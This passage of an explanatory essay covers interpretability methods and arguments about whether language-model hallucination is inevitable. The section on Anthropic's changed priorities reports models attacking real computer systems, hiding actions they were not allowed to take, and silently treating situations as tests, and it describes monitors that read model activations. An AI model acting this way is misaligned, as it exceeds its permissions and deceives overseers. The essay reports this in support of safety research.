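By one measure, the replacement model failed to reproduce about 22% of the original's internal activity. The graph represents the missing part with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model took it from that word. When Claude completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, which the graph could not show. The researchers then simplified the graph further by removing the less influential features and grouping the rest by hand.

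Experiments on the original model provide some protection against a misleading graph. If suppressing the "Texas" features stops the model from naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, those features probably matter. But Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety.

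Good research teams can give quite different accounts of how a language model does even simple addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as one adds hours on a clock. This may be compatible with the two paths in Claude, since a position on a small circle can encode the last digit and a position along the helix can encode the rough size.

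A plausible explanation can also be spurious. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method explains an untrained network as convincingly as a trained one, its explanations are poor evidence of what the trained network learned.

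### Concept bottlenecks

One response is to design a network so that it has to compute its answers from something people can read. In a *concept bottleneck* model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the first part of the network turns the input into a short list of scores for concepts that people have named in advance. The second part computes the answer from those scores alone.

Suppose a network grades arthritis from X-rays of knees using the concepts "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint". It gives one X-ray scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and the second part computes

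$$\text{severity}=2\times 0.9+1\times 0.2=2.0$$

A radiologist who sees no bone spurs on the X-ray can set the first score to zero, which lowers the severity to 0.2. Training such a model requires examples labelled with the concepts as well as the final answers.

The architecture guarantees that the picture can influence the answer only through the two scores. This would still be true with random weights, but the score called "bone spurs" would have nothing to do with bone spurs. The connection between a score and its name comes from training, so the architecture does not guarantee it.

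The main objection is that a concept score may carry information that its name doesn't reveal, which researchers call *leakage*. For example, the network might learn to give bone spurs a score of 0.9 in older patients and 0.8 in younger ones, because age helps to predict severity. A radiologist would read both scores as "bone spurs present", but the second part of the network would add 0.2 to the severity of every older patient. The model would be using age, although nobody had listed age as a concept.

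One response is to train the two parts separately. The second part then learns from the correct labels, which record only whether there are bone spurs, so its training can't push the first part to encode the patient's age in its scores. Another is to round every score to 0 or 1. Rounding leaves less room for hidden information, but it also removes useful information about the size of the spurs or the network's confidence. Even after rounding, the first part could still be slightly more likely to report spurs in an older patient on the same evidence.

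Both replies can make the model less accurate, because a short list of concepts leaves out things that matter for the answer. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, some researchers add a second channel for what the named concepts miss and train it not to carry information about those concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the answer then also depends on things a person can't read.

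### A language model with 33,000 concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, the largest recent attempt to build a language model this way, with 8 billion weights. No list of concepts existed for text in general, so the researchers built a program that extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents, ranging from broad themes such as sports to styles such as sarcasm. The program then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

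An ordinary transformer makes up most of Steerling. Its final list of numbers, $h$, would normally go straight to the step that computes a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits $h$ into a part $\hat k$ built from the named concepts, a part $\hat u$ built from a much larger set of unnamed ones, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. If $W_y$ is the list of weights for token $y$, the token's score is

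$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

If "Rome" scores 2, for example, the named concepts might account for 1.2, the unnamed ones for 0.7 and the remainder for 0.1. A user can see which named concepts contributed most and turn any of them up or down without retraining.

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that this breakdown is exact, but it would also be exact with random weights, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. Its value depends on how much of the score comes from the named concepts and whether their names are accurate. Training encourages both by randomly dropping the remainder, so that the model learns not to rely on it, and by penalizing unnamed concepts that duplicate named ones.

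That penalty measures only covariance, which can miss nonlinear relationships. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the covariance between $x$ and $x^2$ is zero, even though $x$ determines $x^2$. So an unnamed concept could still contain some of the same information as a named one, and turning down the named one might not remove that information's influence.

Madsen and colleagues also accept that leakage can occur, for example when a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The breakdown would still correctly predict what happens when someone turns the concept down, but the label would be incomplete. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour could therefore still use the breakdown, but a reader couldn't rely on the label to decide whether the model has used someone's gender.

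The interpretable architecture seems to reduce performance only modestly. The extra parts account for 4% of the weights. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap in performance between smaller models trained with and without the concepts stayed roughly constant as computing power increased, and the measures of interpretability improved.

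Steerling also learns to fill in hidden tokens during training, which makes it easier to find out which words in a prompt mattered by hiding a word and checking how the output changes. Most language models aren't trained on prompts with missing words, so their output may change because the gap is unfamiliar, not because the word mattered.

None of this explains how the transformer computes the concept scores. A user might learn that a concept for Italian cities raised the score of "Rome", but not why that concept was active. In the X-ray example, the radiologist can compare "bone spurs" with the picture, and an error there is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But a user who sees that Italian cities contributed 0.8 to "Rome" has nothing to compare it with, and the same concept would also have raised the score of "Milan".

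### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, because a neuron with only a few connections is much easier to follow. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

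They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

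The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and an attention operation copies that record to the end of the quotation. Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand.

Another circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It needs two if the list sits inside another list. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among 100 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.02, and the model closes only one.

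Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would make the model leave out a closing bracket. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These results are the paper's best evidence that they understood something about the model, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had been looking for. But understanding the model did not make its output correct, and the Python interpreter would have caught the missing bracket without any knowledge of the model.

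These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark.

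A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable but makes the total sound more impressive than it is. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of the model counts as interpretable even when no one can explain any of the nonzero weights.

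Ordinary models may need less redesign than work on interpretable architectures assumes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that individual neurons in ordinary models are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Neurons they selected without extra training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

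### Explanations that shorten proofs

An explanation of how a network works can also help a computer prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this by trying to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Accuracy here means the share of all possible lists that a network gets right.

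The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which gives its exact accuracy. With 64 possible numbers, this takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four, but more than $10^{36}$ for lists of 20.

The networks have a simple strategy that allows a shorter proof. They pay the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Suppose each number's attention score is at least 5 higher than that of the next smaller number. Softmax then gives the largest of four numbers at least

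$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+3}\approx 0.98$$

of the attention. Suppose also that attending fully to a number puts the score for that answer at least 10 above the score for any other, and that attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by at most 10. The right answer then wins by at least $0.98\times 10-0.02\times 10=9.6$. This proves that the network is right on every list, and the computer only has to check 64 attention scores and a table of 64 by 64 output scores.

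Real networks also contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each of them could have. If four irregularities could each reduce the winning margin by up to 3, the proof has to allow for a total reduction of 12, and it fails if the margin is smaller than that. The network may still get every list right, because the four effects rarely all go in the same direction. Lists for which the proof fails count as mistakes, so a less complete explanation leads to a lower proven accuracy.

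Gross, Agrawal and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The biggest obstacle was that errors accumulated from parts of the network with no apparent structure. This problem would probably be much worse in a large language model, where errors from one layer feed into the next and nobody has a nearly complete explanation of the network.

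A proof of this kind connects understanding with correctness because finding the largest number has an exact specification. Addition has one too, and *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports the full verification of a small transformer that only adds whole numbers. When its developers put it inside a larger network and trained the combined network to subtract as well, that network reused much of the verified part. Addition is only a small part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and no comparable proof covers it.

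### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Such a complete account has proven difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

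There were other reasons besides the difficulty of the original goal. Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this.

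The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers found support for this with other methods.

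The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could include a false detail or omit an important one and still let the second copy recover the numbers fairly well. Simpler tools have related problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that lists the concepts present in a model's middle layers, partly by filtering out spurious words. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the readouts in *PatchLens* show what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model later uses.

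According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's activity into words now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can alert investigators to a problem that the model's replies would have hidden, but finding nothing does not rule out a problem. Even a perfectly accurate description would only show what the model computed, so if the model has learned the wrong city for a landmark, the description will contain the wrong city too.

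## Whether false statements can be ruled out

Reading a model's computation doesn't reveal whether its answer is true, and people have offered three mathematical arguments that models will always give some false answers. The arguments are based on the theory of computation, the statistics of training data, and the fact that language models write one token at a time. The algebra in all three is correct, but each needs extra assumptions before it applies to a real chatbot, and only the third concerns how language models in particular work.

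### A truth for every model to get wrong

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any piece of text and eventually returns another. They assume a ground truth function $f$ gives the one correct answer to every input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with $f$ on at least one input.

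They then show that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is an $f$ that defeats them all. Take three models and three questions whose answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The last row adds 1 to A's answer to question 1, B's answer to question 2 and C's answer to question 3, so every model gets at least one question wrong. This method, *diagonalization*, also works on an infinite list, which can include every model at every stage of training. If the correct answer to question $i$ differs from each of the first $i$ models' answers, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. A program can compute these correct answers by running the models and choosing answers that differ from theirs.

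Xu and colleagues then say that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real world. This is the weak step in their argument. The proof takes the models as given and constructs a truth to contradict them. Facts about our world, such as the Colosseum being in Rome, don't depend on what a model says, and the proof doesn't show that every model gets some of them wrong.

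The paper gives some natural examples of questions that defeat real models. One is to list every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. With $n=30$ there are more than a billion strings, too many for a chatbot to write out. Few people would call it a hallucination if the chatbot said the list was too long, but the paper's definition, taken literally, counts that reply as one because $f$ allows only one answer. Elsewhere the paper accepts that a model can refuse any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. With refusals allowed, the claim is that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

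The proof doesn't depend on layers, attention or tokens. It applies equally to the system LeCun has proposed and to a printed table of facts, so it gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still uses it to conclude that every language model, however large or well trained, will hallucinate on some queries. But Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that also gets information about $f$ from a search engine or database. The argument from random weights has the same exception, for information that doesn't come from training.

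### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, provided users rarely ask those questions. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first ten questions and wrong on all the rest will give a wrong answer, on average, once in every 1,024 questions asked.

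Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, whatever the correct answers and the distribution of questions, a certain training method brings the probability of a false answer as close to zero as desired, given enough data. The training answers must all be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions. The theorem is consistent with the diagonal argument, because an infinite set of errors can have a tiny total probability.

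Their program memorizes every short question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. There are more than $10^{28}$ possible questions of 20 characters using 26 letters and a space, and the theorem would require more training examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can work with much less data unless it assumes something about the structure of language.

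They don't recommend the method but use it to argue that when a chatbot misleads someone today, the fault lies in its data or its algorithms, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain the error. This seems to be a decisive reply to Xu and colleagues. It is not evidence that real models will become reliable, since nobody will ever have as much data as the method needs.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects both the diagonal argument and the argument of Suzuki and colleagues. The diagonal argument fails because real prompts and replies have limited length, so a model could in theory learn them all. The same objection answers the undecidability argument. Suzuki and colleagues' argument fails because the future may not resemble the training data. Bertrand Russell's example is a turkey that was fed at the same time every day until the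 farmer killed it. Bowen Xu concludes that a model can correct errors about facts in its training data but will always make some errors when it generalizes to new cases.

This is true of anything that learns from experience, including people, if it has to answer. Bowen Xu rejects abstention as a solution, because a machine that knows that $1+1=2$ and that $x\times 2=x+x$ ought to be able to work out $1\times 2$. But this shows only that abstaining has a drawback. A second objection is that a detector trained to catch false answers would also have to generalize, and so would make mistakes. This is a good objection to trained detectors, but a calculator multiplies by fixed rules and doesn't generalize from examples.

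### Birthdays that appear once

The statistical argument is much more informative about actual language models. Adam Kalai and three colleagues set it out in OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate*. It concerns a *base model*, which has completed only the first stage of training, where it learns to imitate a large body of text. They argue that the model will produce false statements even if every statement in that text is true.

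Their idea is that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them. Anyone can turn a base model into a judge by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and rejecting it otherwise. The judge then takes a test in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. If $V$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question and $E$ the smallest number of wrong ones, then

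$$\text{model's error rate}\;\ge\;2\times(\text{judge's error rate})-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

The threshold is $1/E$, and $\delta$ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she says there is a 70% chance of rain. The requirement here is weaker, because the model only has to give the answers above the threshold the same total probability as they have in the text it imitates.

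Birthdays are a good example because nothing about a person reveals the date. Suppose 20% of the birthday questions in the training text concern people who appear in it only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people who never appeared in the text. Birthday questions in the text are followed by dates, so a base model also responds with a date. It can only spread its probability over 365 days, 364 of which are wrong. That gives an error rate of $0.2\times 364/365$, or about 19.9%.

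The formula gives the same result. The judge accepts the birthdays it has seen but rejects the 20% of correct answers it has not seen, because each gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. Correct answers make up half the test, so the judge is wrong on 10% of the test, and doubling that gives 20%.

Turing's estimate is reliable only for large samples, and the exact theorem subtracts a further $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With 1,000 examples this term is more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million it is about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% minus $\delta$.

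Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" about everyone it has never seen. It makes no errors, and the bound correctly falls to zero. The model gives the answers above the threshold a total probability of 1, because "I don't know" is now one of them. Those answers have a total probability of only 0.8 in the text, so $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels the 20%.

A base model won't do this by itself. If it gave the answers above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying those probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Later training can optimize for other goals. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, and note that models can become less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. They state that hallucinations are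 inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

Like the diagonal argument, this one doesn't depend on transformers. It also doesn't depend on predicting the next word, which Kalai and colleagues regard as no more significant here than the fact that people speak one word at a time. But an architecture can add errors of its own. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based only on the previous two. If one prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" and another is the same but starts with "He", a trigram model has the same input, "out of", for both. It therefore can't favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, whatever its weights.

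That flaw is permanent in the old architecture, and a new architecture fixed it. Other mistakes don't come from the architecture, although they seem to. For example, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. Like other language models, it receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 also receives tokens, but it counts letters reliably because it first writes the word out letter by letter, so tokens alone don't explain the mistake.

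### A one per cent chance of error at every token

In the slides for his Harvard lecture, LeCun gives the argument that most directly blames the way language models write. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$ and $n=100$, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun's slide describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling such models doomed in September 2025.

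Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes every token has the same probability of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

The easiest assumption to reject is that every token has the same probability of error. After "The Colosseum is in the city", the word "of" is nearly certain, and an error is more likely in the name that follows. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose one error rate for a few key tokens and another for the rest. If a 100-token answer has 9 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always right, the whole answer is correct 91% of the time.

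Confining errors to key tokens doesn't make a correct answer more likely if the overall error rate stays the same. With an average of one error per 100 tokens, all on those 9 key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is 35%, slightly worse than LeCun's 37%. The exponential decline disappears only if longer texts have a smaller share of key tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that they do, but the 9% they cite is a single measured share. If it stays at 9%, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens and, with a 1% chance of error on each, is entirely correct about once in 8,500 attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, not a curve fitted to data.

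The assumption that mistakes are independent also fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, and found that they made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering had less of it. Mistakes therefore cluster, which for a given average rate leaves more answers with no mistakes but makes an answer harder to correct once it contains one.

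### Whether models recover

Recovery matters most, because even a small chance of it changes the shape of the curve. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of putting the model on the wrong track, and each step on the wrong track has a 10% chance of bringing it back. The probability that the model is on the right track then levels off at about 91% ($0.10/0.11$) as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether a model that allows for recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but has not reported results.

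LeCun could object that his $e$ counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, so recovery is ruled out by definition. That protects the formula but makes 1% a very strange guess. A model that has written "the capital of Australia is Sydney" can continue with "no, that's wrong, it's Canberra". Almost no single token makes a correct answer impossible as long as the model can keep writing, and nobody has measured how many do.

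Models vary a lot in whether they correct themselves. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning that models write before they answer. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the inserted error in place but still reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked, and recovered in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set.

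*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) is less encouraging. Four open models, among them Llama-3.1-8B, solved fewer than 40% of problems after a mistake, even when the researchers told them where it was. Without help, the models mostly failed to notice the mistake, but they tended to abandon the mistaken path when an outside program inserted an expression of doubt. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on one test of logical pattern-matching. The assumption that models never recover is therefore false, but they can't be relied on to recover by themselves.

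A system can also correct errors that the model inside it would miss. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model and repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

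$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$ and a lead of four votes, a move goes wrong about once in 96 million times, and all 1,048,575 moves are right with probability 98.9%. Without voting, that probability is $0.99^{1{,}048{,}575}$, which is effectively zero. Their system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models. They also discarded badly formatted replies, because they took bad formatting as a sign that the reasoning might be faulty too.

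The puzzle suits this method unusually well, since its steps are known in advance and have clear right answers. Voting can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. LeCun might also say that a million rounds of voting amount to the major redesign he had in mind. But the voting was added in the program around the network, and the network itself didn't change.

### Points for saying "I don't know"

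When Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Inconsistent answers like these are at least a sign that the model should have abstained. *Why language models hallucinate* attributes much of this guessing to the way developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong, and only the tenth might give some credit for "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing.

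The paper proposes that benchmarks state a confidence level $t$, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and subtract $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ can then expect to score

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

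In its web announcement, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column gives their scores under the proposed rule with $t=0.5$, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
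| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but scores far lower under the new rule. Both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which gives a score of zero. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on less than half of the questions it answered.

A scoring rule like this rewards a model for accurately estimating how likely it is to be right, but training still has to produce those estimates. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would make some false statements, up to one in ten of its answers at $t=0.9$. Raising $t$ towards 1 would remove nearly all of these errors, but the model would then abstain on almost everything it wasn't certain of.

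Recent measurements suggest that models have some of the necessary information but don't use it well. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring token that would begin an abstention. This comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain about 98% of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

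The same difference in the models' scores was usually larger for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so it carried information about which questions could be answered. Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of the network in earlier layers made answering more likely, and that parts in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly. A small classifier that took the activity of these parts as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

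Telling a model to abstain can also work. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, asked three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of which they should have declined. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o gave an answer it shouldn't have on 30% of the 50 questions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 50%. The instruction cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but it also made GPT-4o decline one of the ten questions it could have answered.

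A separate program that blocked unstable or unsupported answers never blocked an answer to an answerable question. But when two sources contradicted each other, it let through 70% of GPT-4o's replies, because the model consistently based its answers on one of the sources.

These rates don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues measured models with 3 to 14 billion weights, Hintsanen's models are older still, and SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard. A hallucination rate depends on the questions as well as the model, and the rate for unanswerable questions can be several times the rate for the questions people usually ask.

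### What abstention costs

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies how much a system can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. The paper defines the system's coverage as the set of questions it always answers, and shows that for some subjects complete coverage is impossible.

Some statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication can be proved from the usual axioms, some can be disproved, and the axioms leave the rest unsettled. Logicians proved long ago that no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may say anything, including "I don't know", about the rest. So a program that always finishes and is never wrong must abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved.

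A program could search through all possible proofs. It would eventually find a proof or disproof of any statement that has one, but it would search forever on a statement that has neither. The difficulty is deciding when the program should stop and output "I don't know".

There must also be infinitely many missing answers. If there were only a thousand, a programmer could add them in a table, but the resulting program cannot exist. As with the diagonal argument, though, people may almost never ask the questions in this infinite set. Imamura describes the result as a worst case and does not estimate how often a real system would have to abstain.

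The subject of the statements matters here, though the architecture again does not. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle decide whether any statement is true. In practice, the time it needs can grow so fast that Xu and colleagues include this arithmetic in their list of problems on which language models will hallucinate. A system can avoid false answers by saying that it ran out of time, but it then leaves some statements undecided.

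### What OpenAI said and what others reported

In its announcement, OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." Some coverage of the paper instead reported that OpenAI had shown the problem to be unfixable. That idea was already circulating seven months earlier, when Suzuki and colleagues cited a journalist, Jones, for the statement that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

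Readers could understandably conclude that hallucinations are inevitable. Just before denying this, the announcement says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. It also calls hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models. The paper proves that base models make errors even when their training data contain none, and it cites a paper by Xu and colleagues with "inevitable" in its title, though it does so to disagree.

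These results support separate claims. A model that can't answer some questions doesn't have to answer them falsely. A proof about base models doesn't cover a chatbot that developers have trained further and connected to a search engine. Xu and colleagues' theorem is about a ground truth constructed to contradict the model, so it doesn't strengthen a statistical argument about birthdays.

OpenAI's point that a model can abstain when uncertain shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but not that developers can train a broadly useful model that always recognizes when it is uncertain. Abstaining when uncertain also doesn't prevent errors the model makes with confidence. Search doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the paper acknowledges, because ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

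### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, people can already exclude one important kind of false statement almost completely, without needing a model that never errs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

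The agents write each step of such a proof in a formal language, and a *proof assistant* such as Lean checks that the step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Proof assistants apply fixed rules and don't learn from examples, so the objection that a detector must generalize doesn't apply to them. If a step is wrong, the proof assistant rejects it and the agents can try again.

If the model were replaced with one that writes random tokens, the system would still never present an invalid proof as valid, though it would hardly ever present a proof at all. The guarantee therefore belongs to the system and not to the network. Constrained decoding similarly guarantees a valid format whatever the weights are, but people care far more about whether a proof is valid than whether its format is.

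None of the three arguments rules out this system. Its rules of logic come from outside the training data, which is the exception Xu and colleagues allow. If no proof passes, the system can say so, and Kalai's bound doesn't apply to a system that abstains. LeCun's formula favours the system because it can retry a step. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 of them all fail is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. A single draft with a 1% error rate and no way to recover from errors would almost certainly fail before the end of a proof as long as Fermat's.

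What the proof assistant can't tell is whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for every whole number $n$ above 2, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n+b^n=c^n$$

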